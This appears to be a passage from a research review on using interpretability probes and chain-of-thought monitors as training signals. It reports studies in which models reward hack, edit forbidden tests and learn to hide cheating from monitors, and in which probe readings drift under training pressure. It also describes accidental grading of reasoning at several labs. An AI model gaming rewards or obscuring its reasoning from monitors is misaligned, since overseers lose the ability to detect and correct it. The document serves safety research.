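A bottleneck also lets a person correct a concept and recompute the answer. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were replaced, the independent version did best, because its second part had learned from true concepts. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others, because its second part then received predicted concepts, which it had never seen in training. Corrections have no effect on the network that predicts concepts as extra outputs, although it had the lowest error on the birds.

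Koh and colleagues trained one joint network on the X-rays with λ set to 0.01, which gave the concept loss very little weight. Correcting that network's concepts to their true values slightly raised its error. The network's answer depended on the supervised units, but their values no longer matched the concepts well.

Suppose such a network outputs 0.90 for "bone spur" when a knee has a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.97 when it has a spur and severe arthritis. Both round to 1, which is correct, but the second part of the network can use the difference to predict severity. A radiologist who corrects both values to 1 removes that information. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not contain.

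### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) exposed leakage by training networks with a single concept in the bottleneck and comparing them with a predictor given only that concept's true value. The predictor's error shows how well the answer can be predicted from the concept alone. The joint network had a far lower error, so its bottleneck was conveying much more than the concept. The independent and sequential networks performed about as well as the predictor, since their bottlenecks were trained only to predict the concept.

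Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people as male or female, and uses its score for "young" to pass on the name of a basketball team. The paper proposes a leakage score based on how much better the learned concepts predict the answer than the true concepts do, beginning with the concepts least related to it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition formally as

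I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Y is the answer, C the true concept, Ĉ the network's version of it, and I the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about the other. The paper distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, in which the score for one reveals more about another than their true values would.

Such quantities are difficult to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their leakage measure mainly on synthetic data, where they controlled the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the type of classifier they used to estimate it.

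A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. A standard bottleneck scored 0.0523, and two more flexible designs scored 0.0982 and 0.1084. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Choosing a design by this score alone would therefore favor ECBM, even though its concepts explain the least about its answers.

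The simplest way to limit leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.97. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc restriction on what the bottleneck can carry, and notes that the opposite approach, giving each concept a whole vector, tends to increase leakage. A milder measure is sequential training. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, it reduces leakage because the concept predictor never trains on the answer, and it avoids the mismatch between true and predicted concepts that occurs in independent training.

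Rounding resembles the fixed states that gave perfect scores on graph algorithms, but it can't be expected to work as well for identifying birds, because an algorithm's state contains everything the next step needs, while a list of 112 bird attributes may omit something that distinguishes two species. A network restricted to the list will then confuse them. Leakage can make up for such omissions, which helps explain why the joint version identified birds better than the other two.

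### Hidden reasoning steps

The newest of these experiments involve language models that reason in latent tokens before they answer. Each latent token is a vector of the model's own activations, which the model receives as its next input.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* compared several ways of supervising these vectors, using GPT-2 and an enlarged version of GSM8K. One is the method described earlier, which replaces written steps with vectors in stages. A second loss can tie each vector to the step it replaced. One version of this loss keeps the vector close to the average of the vectors for the words in that step. Another requires a decoder to reconstruct those words from the vector.

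| Training | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 18.7 |
| Hidden steps, loss on the answer only | 18.3 |
| Hidden steps in stages, close to the average word vector | 23.2 |
| Hidden steps in stages, no second loss | 31.2 |
| Hidden steps in stages, with a decoder | 34.9 |
| The same, with two vectors per step | 39.1 |
| Written reasoning | 43.1 |

When the loss covered only the answer, hidden steps were no better than no reasoning. Most of the gradient reached the first vector and little reached the later ones. Adding the decoder to this version left accuracy at 18.2 per cent, and introducing the vectors gradually, but without written steps as targets, gave 18.7 per cent. The improvement therefore came from having to predict the remaining written steps. It also depended on resetting the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) at each stage. Without the resets,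 accuracy fell from 31.2 to 24.7 per cent.

The average word vector was a poor target mainly because the model failed to produce useful vectors of its own when constrained to match it. The information missing from the average mattered less, since a model given the correct averages answered 41.2 per cent of the problems. As in FitNets, a more flexible target worked better than a rigid one.

To find out what the hidden steps represented, the researchers froze each trained model and trained a new decoder to recover the written steps from its vectors. The decoder recovered the steps more accurately from models with higher accuracy, and less accurately for later steps in the chain, so the vectors held some of the intended content. But the researchers did not test whether replacing a vector with one from another problem changed the answer, and they cite causal tests by others in which hidden steps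 often turned out to be shortcuts. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as process supervision. The staged replacement comes from Coconut. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* classifies it as process supervision because written steps serve as targets along the way. *SIM-CoT* (2025) classifies it as answer-level supervision because training doesn't specify which vector should hold which step. SIM-CoT's own method trains a decoder to match each vector to one written step, then removes the decoder so that the finished model runs almost as fast as one that answers directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) calls this matching strong supervision. Its example of weak supervision is CODI, in which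 a model with hidden steps learns from a teacher that reasons in writing, without a separate target for each vector.

The same paper points out that developers could keep SIM-CoT's decoder and use it to read the hidden steps while the model runs. Its output would show which written step each vector most resembles, but not whether the answer depends on that step.

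## Experiments that use interpretability readings as training signals

Researchers can look up the correct intermediate values for a sorting algorithm or a photograph of a bird, but they have no such labels for whether a model's activations represent a false claim or an attempt to cheat. A developer who wants to train on such a property has to rely on a probe's estimate, and training may weaken the correlation between the estimate and the property. Several teams have measured how this training affects the model's behaviour and the probe.

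### Rewarding corrections that a probe rates highly

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. Checking long factual answers is expensive because a stronger model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, has to search the web for each claim. The team therefore collected Gemini's verdicts on a limited set of examples and trained small probes to predict those verdicts from Gemma's activations.

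The training pipeline has four steps:

1. Gemma answers a factual question at length. One probe finds where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If this probability is high, the system opens a separate conversation and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. One reward probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. Each estimates the probability that the response properly deals with the error.
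4. Reinforcement learning makes highly scored responses more likely.

The reward also includes ratings of legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma generates as text. These ratings are multiplied by the probe's score, so a high probe score cannot make up for unreadable text. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team adjusted the reward to maintain about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

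During training, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not on the model being trained, so that model can gain reward only through the text it writes.

The complete system, which picked the best of 32 sampled responses to each flagged claim, reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims in the first place.
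- 35 disappeared because the system inserted retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 disappeared because a retraction or correction dealt with the false claim itself.
- 42 remained.

Without the probes, the trained model would achieve only the first 10 percentage points of the reduction in hallucinations. Much of the rest doesn't require training. The trained system reduced hallucinations by 31 per cent when the team kept the corrections out of the running text, and the untrained Gemma achieved a comparable reduction with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections.

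Several checks suggest that the 10 per cent reduction is genuine. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9 per cent of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a consistent error in its judgement could look like an improvement. The team audited samples by hand to guard against this.

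The monitoring probes detected only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, Gemma corrected 22 per cent and properly retracted 36 per cent. The team also sampled 256 responses per hallucination from the original model. Choosing among them by the reward probes' scores gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's ratings of its own responses. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

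After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, and the probes selected equally good responses. The test covered only one training run, but it showed no sign that training had made the probes less reliable. They concluded that correcting errors had been easier to learn than evading the probes, but cautioned that further training might change this.

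### Penalising hacks that a monitor detects

Wong and colleagues studied the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads the model being trained. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, three tasks that it could exploit:

- **Programming.** The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but its program could replace the tests.
- **Medical advice.** The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion.
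- **Biographies.** The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model could invent them.

The researchers repeated each condition ten times with the training data in a different order. In the programming task, all unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking. The researchers then added a monitor, either a probe trained on examples of deception from other settings or a larger language model that judged the finished response. Each flagged attempt lost 3 points, as much as a correct program earned. Training used this penalty only as a number and did not backpropagate gradients through the probe. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

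### Why the pattern of errors matters

To find out whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues built artificial ones by randomly flipping 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the true labels. Those with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the models trained with these artificial monitors solved at least as many problems.

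The rewards help to explain this. Suppose the model can honestly solve 35 per cent of the problems, which was roughly the rate when hacking broke out. With random errors and 90 per cent accuracy, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work gets a higher average reward than hacking however the model words its hacks, because the monitor's mistakes don't depend on the wording. A different monitor might also catch 90 per cent of hacks but always miss the same tenth, such as those in one style. Both monitors would get the same score in a test before training. But if training makes that style more common, the average reward for hacking rises towards 3.5.

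A monitor's accuracy before training measures how often it is wrong about the responses that exist at that point, but not whether its errors follow a pattern that a model can learn during training. Before training on the programming task, two of the judges had almost the same accuracy, 85.7 per cent for Qwen3 235B and 85.2 per cent for GLM 5.1, and each caught 67 per cent of hacks. Yet models trained with Qwen as the judge solved 12.7 per cent of the test problems, while those trained with GLM solved 19.4 per cent. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the researchers wanted to test more judges before relying on this.

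The Qwen judge also rewarded hacking slightly more than honest work from the start. It caught 67 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of honest attempts, which by the same calculation makes hacking worth about 1.48 points and honest work about 1.45. Any drop in the share of hacks it caught would widen that gap. In the first three runs with the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in that training, fell by between 30 and 34 per cent on the same runs. A second judge is therefore of limited use as a held-out test if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

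### How training changed the probe's readings

A probe can miss a hack because of the text the model wrote or because training changed how the model represents that text. Wong and colleagues separated these causes by running the same text through the trained model and the original one. Any difference in the probe's score must come from changes in the activations. They called this difference "representation drift."

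With the standard probe penalty, the drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all of these runs, the model first produced hacks that the probe would have missed even in the original model. The activations shifted only later, when hacking was already common. The drift was strongest in the layer the probe read and weaker in a nearby layer. Probes on a much earlier layer and on two later layers showed no downward drift, so a developer might still detect the hacks from those layers.

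The drift can occur without any visible misbehaviour. In one run, the researchers set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60 per cent of attempts at the start, all of them honest. The model never began to hack, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But after training, the probe caught 48 per cent of hacks saved from other runs, down from 89 per cent before.

A better-targeted probe did not fully solve the problem, because it had to match a run closely to stay accurate. The researchers trained one on hacks from the first three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as the monitor. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking, and their average drift was zero. In seven runs with new data orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32.

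### What reduced reward hacking

Making penalties larger or more frequent reduced hacking but increased drift. At the extreme, the penalty outweighed the reward for correct programs. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into producing worthless answers that the probe did not flag.

Screening avoids this pressure by dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. It eliminated drift in the probe runs because a lower probe score no longer led to a higher reward, but hacks that the probe missed still counted as successes. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. A program was labelled a hack only if it replaced the tests and did not solve the problem, so correct programs that also replaced the tests stayed in training. Reinforcing them made replacing the tests more common.

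Easier problems also reduced hacking. On a set where the model initially solved 49 per cent of problems instead of 20 per cent, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100 to 60 per cent. This may be because honest attempts earn more when the model succeeds more often. In the calculation above, an honest attempt with the artificial 90 per cent monitor is worth 0.80 points at a 20 per cent success rate, the same as a hack, but 1.67 points at 49 per cent. Doubling the training time on the easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

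The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They used easier problems, more sensitive thresholds and a stronger model as the judge, and they screened the probes.

| Task | Monitor | Change in hacking rate, standard design | Change in hacking rate, improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | none | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
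| Biographies | Probe | none | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | none | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole. The biography probe did much worse, catching 68 per cent of false claims in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged. In this task, the easier problems and the screening made results slightly worse. Wong and colleagues concluded that no method eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

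### Reducing toxicity with two training methods

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) asked whether probes still work after a model has trained on their scores. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments. Each probe was a linear classifier applied to the average activations of one layer.

The first method used direct preference optimisation (DPO). The original model generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and the researchers used a probe to select the least and most toxic response to each. Training then made the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic. For comparison, the researchers also selected pairs with an ordinary text classifier. The second method trained the model to imitate toxic comments, to simulate a developer who wants the information in an unfiltered dataset,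 and added the probe's toxicity estimate as a loss term. Gradients passed through the probe into the model's activations, but the probe itself stayed fixed.

After training, Wehner and Fritz tested probes that they had held out of training and new probes that they trained on the changed model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

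| Training | Toxic responses (%) | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no probe | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, loss on one probe | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, loss on ten probes | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses about 23 per cent of the time. DPO with a probe reduced this rate almost as much as DPO with the text classifier, and the held-out probes remained more accurate. In the imitation runs, the probe used for training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without a probe. New probes recovered the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz concluded that a developer who can retrain probes has little need for a large set of them.

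Retraining the probes did not always help, though. After DPO with the text classifier, new probes did even worse than the old ones. No probe influenced that run, so evasion cannot explain the loss of accuracy. Training without a probe can also make a concept harder to read from a model's activations.

Wehner and Fritz suggested that DPO preserved the probes' accuracy because the model needs to keep the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones. A simpler explanation for the lack of evasion is that the probe scored the original model's activations before training began, so no later change in activations could improve the training signal. This doesn't explain why the probe version also did better than the classifier version.

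The evidence is weak. The study ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11 and 14 per cent is three responses. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. If training lowers the scores of toxic responses from 0.9 to 0.4 and those of harmless ones from 0.2 to 0.1, the AUC remains perfect, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 misses all the toxic responses. Wehner and Fritz believed that something like this happened in the imitation runs, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

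### Removing a direction instead of scoring it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't reward or penalise a reading. It removes a chosen direction from the activations during training, so that the model has to learn its task without it. If h is a vector of activations and v is a direction of length 1, each pass through the network replaces h with

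h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the reading h · v is 2. The replacement, h′ = (0.8, −0.6), has a reading of 0. The later layers receive the same h′ however strongly h points along v, so a change along v cannot reduce the loss. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction and test the model.

The method was tested mainly on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the method reduced these answers in the original study about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter model.

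Drake and Eberstadt repeated the test on a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a single direction derived from a misaligned model's answers. In three runs with this direction removed, between 0.8 and 2.0 per cent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with between 5.1 and 10.0 per cent when they removed a random direction instead. In the run for which they give both figures, the model still wrote insecure code almost as often as the control (8.0 against 10.4 per cent), so it had learned most of the narrow task. They estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions they used for evaluation, which may make the result look better than it is.

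The effect was stronger, but less selective, in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to give bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed directions taken from the model before any fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Those directions may partly represent reckless advice in one field, and Nadaf could not tell whether removing them had removed misalignment or the ability to play a bad character at all.

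A similar intervention can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt also trained models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misaligned direction by subtracting a fixed amount along it. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Random directions did not have this effect, and the result held in three runs at each size. A model can compensate for a fixed subtraction by moving further along the direction, but it can't do this when the direction is removed entirely.

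Drake and Eberstadt argued instead that misalignment is a shortcut when a model learns insecure code, but part of the solution when the training data is openly harmful, so working against the direction makes the model compensate. Nadaf's result complicates this account, because full removal worked on openly bad advice. The fine-tuning also differed, as Nadaf trained a small set of added weights, whereas Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights in the medical runs.

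### Penalising internal features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tackled the same problem with a loss term. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They selected features that could both cause misaligned answers in a normal model and reduce them in a misaligned one. For each feature that rises with misalignment, the loss includes

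relu(z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's value in the model being trained and z₀ is its value in a frozen copy on the same text. If z₀ is 0.5, a value of 0.8 adds 0.09 to the loss and a value of 0.4 adds nothing. Gradients pass through the reading, so training can lower it directly.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of bad training data. The model's performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 per cent, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. A loss on an internal reading can therefore change behaviour as intended, at least for a while. Misalignment returned with prolonged training, however, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that it then operated through other features or layers.

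Nadaf reports that when the directions were fully removed, misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data. This suggests that removal is harder to get around than a penalty. But the penalty was tested in a different study, with different models, directions and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal.

### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | Do gradients pass through the reading? | Whose activations? | Result |
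|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, reward | No | Frozen original model | Probes still worked on the trained model |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | No | Model being trained | Most runs hacked, and readings drifted |
| Wong and colleagues, screening | No | Model being trained | No drift, but some hacks escaped |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | No | Original model, before training | Held-out probes stayed accurate |
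| Wehner and Fritz, loss term | Yes | Model being trained | Small loss of accuracy, which new probes recovered |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, loss term | Yes | Model being trained, compared with a frozen copy | Less misalignment, which returned with long training |
| Drake and Eberstadt, removal | No reading to score | Model being trained | Less misalignment, and most of the narrow skill remained |

Some of the differences were tested directly. Wong and colleagues varied one factor at a time, with ten runs each: the pattern of errors, the size of the penalty, screening and the difficulty of the problems. The removal studies compared chosen directions with random ones. These results are the most reliable, although each applies to only one or a few models.

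Probes that read a frozen copy of the original model kept their accuracy, while those that read the model being trained often did not. This suggests that using a frozen copy helps, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and rewards. The programming runs suggest that this protection is limited. The probe would have missed the first undetected hacks even if it had read a frozen copy, because it also gave them low scores on the original model's activations.

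The role of gradients is also unclear. Wehner and Fritz's loss term only slightly damaged the probes, while Wong and colleagues found substantial drift without any gradients through the probe. These results don't show that gradients are safer, because Wehner and Fritz's toxicity runs were much shorter and hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the two methods they compared also differed in data and objective.

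There is better evidence that the difficulty of acceptable behaviour matters, because easier programming problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Having an easy acceptable option may also have helped Prasad and colleagues, since a model that doesn't know the right fact can still retract a false one, but they did not vary this difficulty. Retraining the probe is the least explored of these choices. Wehner and Fritz kept each probe fixed while the model trained on its scores, so the recovery they measured afterwards doesn't show whether repeated retraining could keep up with a model that is still changing.

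## What happened when training penalised written reasoning

Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, much as they monitor activations with a probe, by having a second language model flag signs of reward hacking. If each flag lowers the reward, training may reduce the flags without reducing the hacking. OpenAI tested this in a planned experiment. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI later found that they had accidentally exposed reasoning to rewards.

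### OpenAI's experiment

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used a monitor only to observe OpenAI's most advanced model of the time as it trained on programming tasks. The model discovered two widespread ways to succeed without passing all the tests. A monitor based on the weaker GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of these hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60 per cent when it could see only the actions and outputs.

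The researchers then tested a penalty on a less advanced model. The model had to change a small codebase so that failing tests passed, and it could edit the tests although its instructions forbade this. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed some of the original ones. This check missed other kinds of cheating, but it did not depend on the model's written reasoning.

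One version of the model earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated more and more, and wrote about it so openly in its reasoning that the monitor eventually caught almost every case. The other version earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor, which read only the reasoning, raised no flag. This version produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

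As with penalties from probes, open cheating now received less reward than honest work, but cheating that the monitor missed still received the full reward, so training made undetected cheating more common.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, letting each model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalised model did better under this filter too. From about a quarter of the way through, more and more of its accepted solutions were cheats, while the rate for the unpenalised model stayed low. The filter's drawback was that midway through training, the unpenalised model often produced no acceptable attempt.

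A developer with an independent measure of cheating could stop training before the reasoning became misleading. Baker and colleagues doubted that such a measure would be available for more complex and varied tasks. They suggested that it may be safer to leave reasoning unpenalised and accept a less capable or more expensive model, a trade-off they called a "monitorability tax". The cheating in their experiment was simple enough for the model to carry out without reasoning about it in writing. More complex hacks may be harder to carry out without written reasoning, at least for models of that time.

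### Google's accidental penalty

Google's evidence comes from an accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted on the forum LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

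Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent during training. But the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common.

The table uses invented counts to show how these figures could fit together. The counts are calculated as if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the associated features.

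| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 1,000 | 390 |
| Shortcuts taken | 250 | 315 |
| Shortcuts discussed in the reasoning | 222 | 200 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 28 | 115 |

A developer who saw only the 61 per cent drop might expect about 98 shortcuts at the end, but there were 315. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled.

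The share of unmentioned shortcuts can mislead too. If unmentioned shortcuts had stayed at 28 while discussed ones fell from 222 to 49, the share would also have risen to 36.4 per cent, but the total would have dropped to 77, which would have been a real improvement. The features of the solutions are therefore essential evidence, and they suggest that hacking increased.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from view, hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, because cheating also increased in OpenAI's unpenalised model. The penalty affected the reasoning less than in OpenAI's experiment, since the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end.

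### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it still did not train on the model's reasoning. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that computes rewards. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

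Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In a separate test, replacing the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its success on mathematics problems. The model was therefore not relying on a code hidden in its wording for those problems, but the test could not show whether the model left anything out of its written reasoning.

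Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* pointed out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier one had affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, estimated that in a couple of weeks one person could have built a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors. One check would be to change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and see whether the reward changes.

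In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of their rewards. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders had access to that reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that it had made the same mistake. It had given some of its language-model graders the reasoning of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

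### What an accidental run can show

A training run with an accidental error shows what happens on a developer's real tasks and at the scale of its real training, which small experiments may not reproduce. But developers usually have no second model trained the same way without the error, and often have no independent count of the behaviour in question. Baker and colleagues had both a comparison model and an independent count.

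OpenAI therefore had to look for indirect evidence of harm. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Its measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

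Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect. For example, the model might mention a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader might give only those attempts a lower score. That would be 15 of every million attempts overall, too few to noticeably change the grader's average score. Training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and OpenAI would lose evidence of a serious problem. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that training had suppressed concerning statements.

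Such small effects matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood Research guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader saw 1.5 per cent of them and the reasoning changed the grader's score 1 per cent of the time, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let the reasoning influence the reward. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and those amounts of training did not change the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but warned that rare statements about bad intentions might disappear at a different rate.

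### Rewards that depend only on the output

Training can change a model's reasoning even if the reward ignores it. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training outputs to look good may also affect the reasoning, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns. GRPO reinforces whole attempts, so harmless-looking reasoning that tends to come before highly rewarded outputs also becomes more common.

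Baker and colleagues listed several other indirect pressures. One is a penalty on length, which may lead a model to do more of its reasoning in its activations. Another arises when developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks, because hacks that the monitor misses continue to earn rewards.

Earlier studies, including one by Drori and colleagues in 2025, had trained models under pressure from monitors and found that their reasoning could become less revealing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used no monitor in training. They rewarded three models for outputs that contradicted the instructions:

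- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward.
- **Judging.** The model had to score two responses that people liked equally, but earned the most for favouring the one from Google's Gemini.
- **Programming.** The prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

These models hacked in 87 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 5 per cent for models trained on rewards that matched the instructions. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the length task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long.

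Yan and Hewitt concluded that the models mainly reasoned about what the prompt asked for while learning to produce whatever earned the reward. To fix this, they had a language model infer a description of the reward from past attempts and their scores, then added this description to the training prompts. The models began to discuss the reward openly, and the two measures of monitorability rose by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points.

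By contrast, OpenAI's unpenalised model had openly discussed its cheating, although its reward also depended only on the result. The tasks may explain the difference. A model has to choose a series of actions to edit tests, but it can write a longer answer or shift a score without planning to.

A KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, can also make its reasoning unrevealing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models, found that adding this penalty led a model to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt.

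Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover from rewards on outputs affects monitoring more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI does. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported signs of a wider change in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In its tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

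### What developers now allow

Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa gave the accidental run as an example of why. OpenAI treats grading reasoning as an error and has an automatic system to detect it. Anthropic said in its April 2026 report that it did not train against monitors that read reasoning or activations, except for the technical error and some imitation data it had filtered using the reasoning of earlier models.

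Anthropic uses its monitors to find problems, then tries to identify the underlying cause, such as a faulty reward, and tests its fix on a separate evaluation. The monitors serve as a held-out test, so a lower rate of flags is still evidence of better behaviour.

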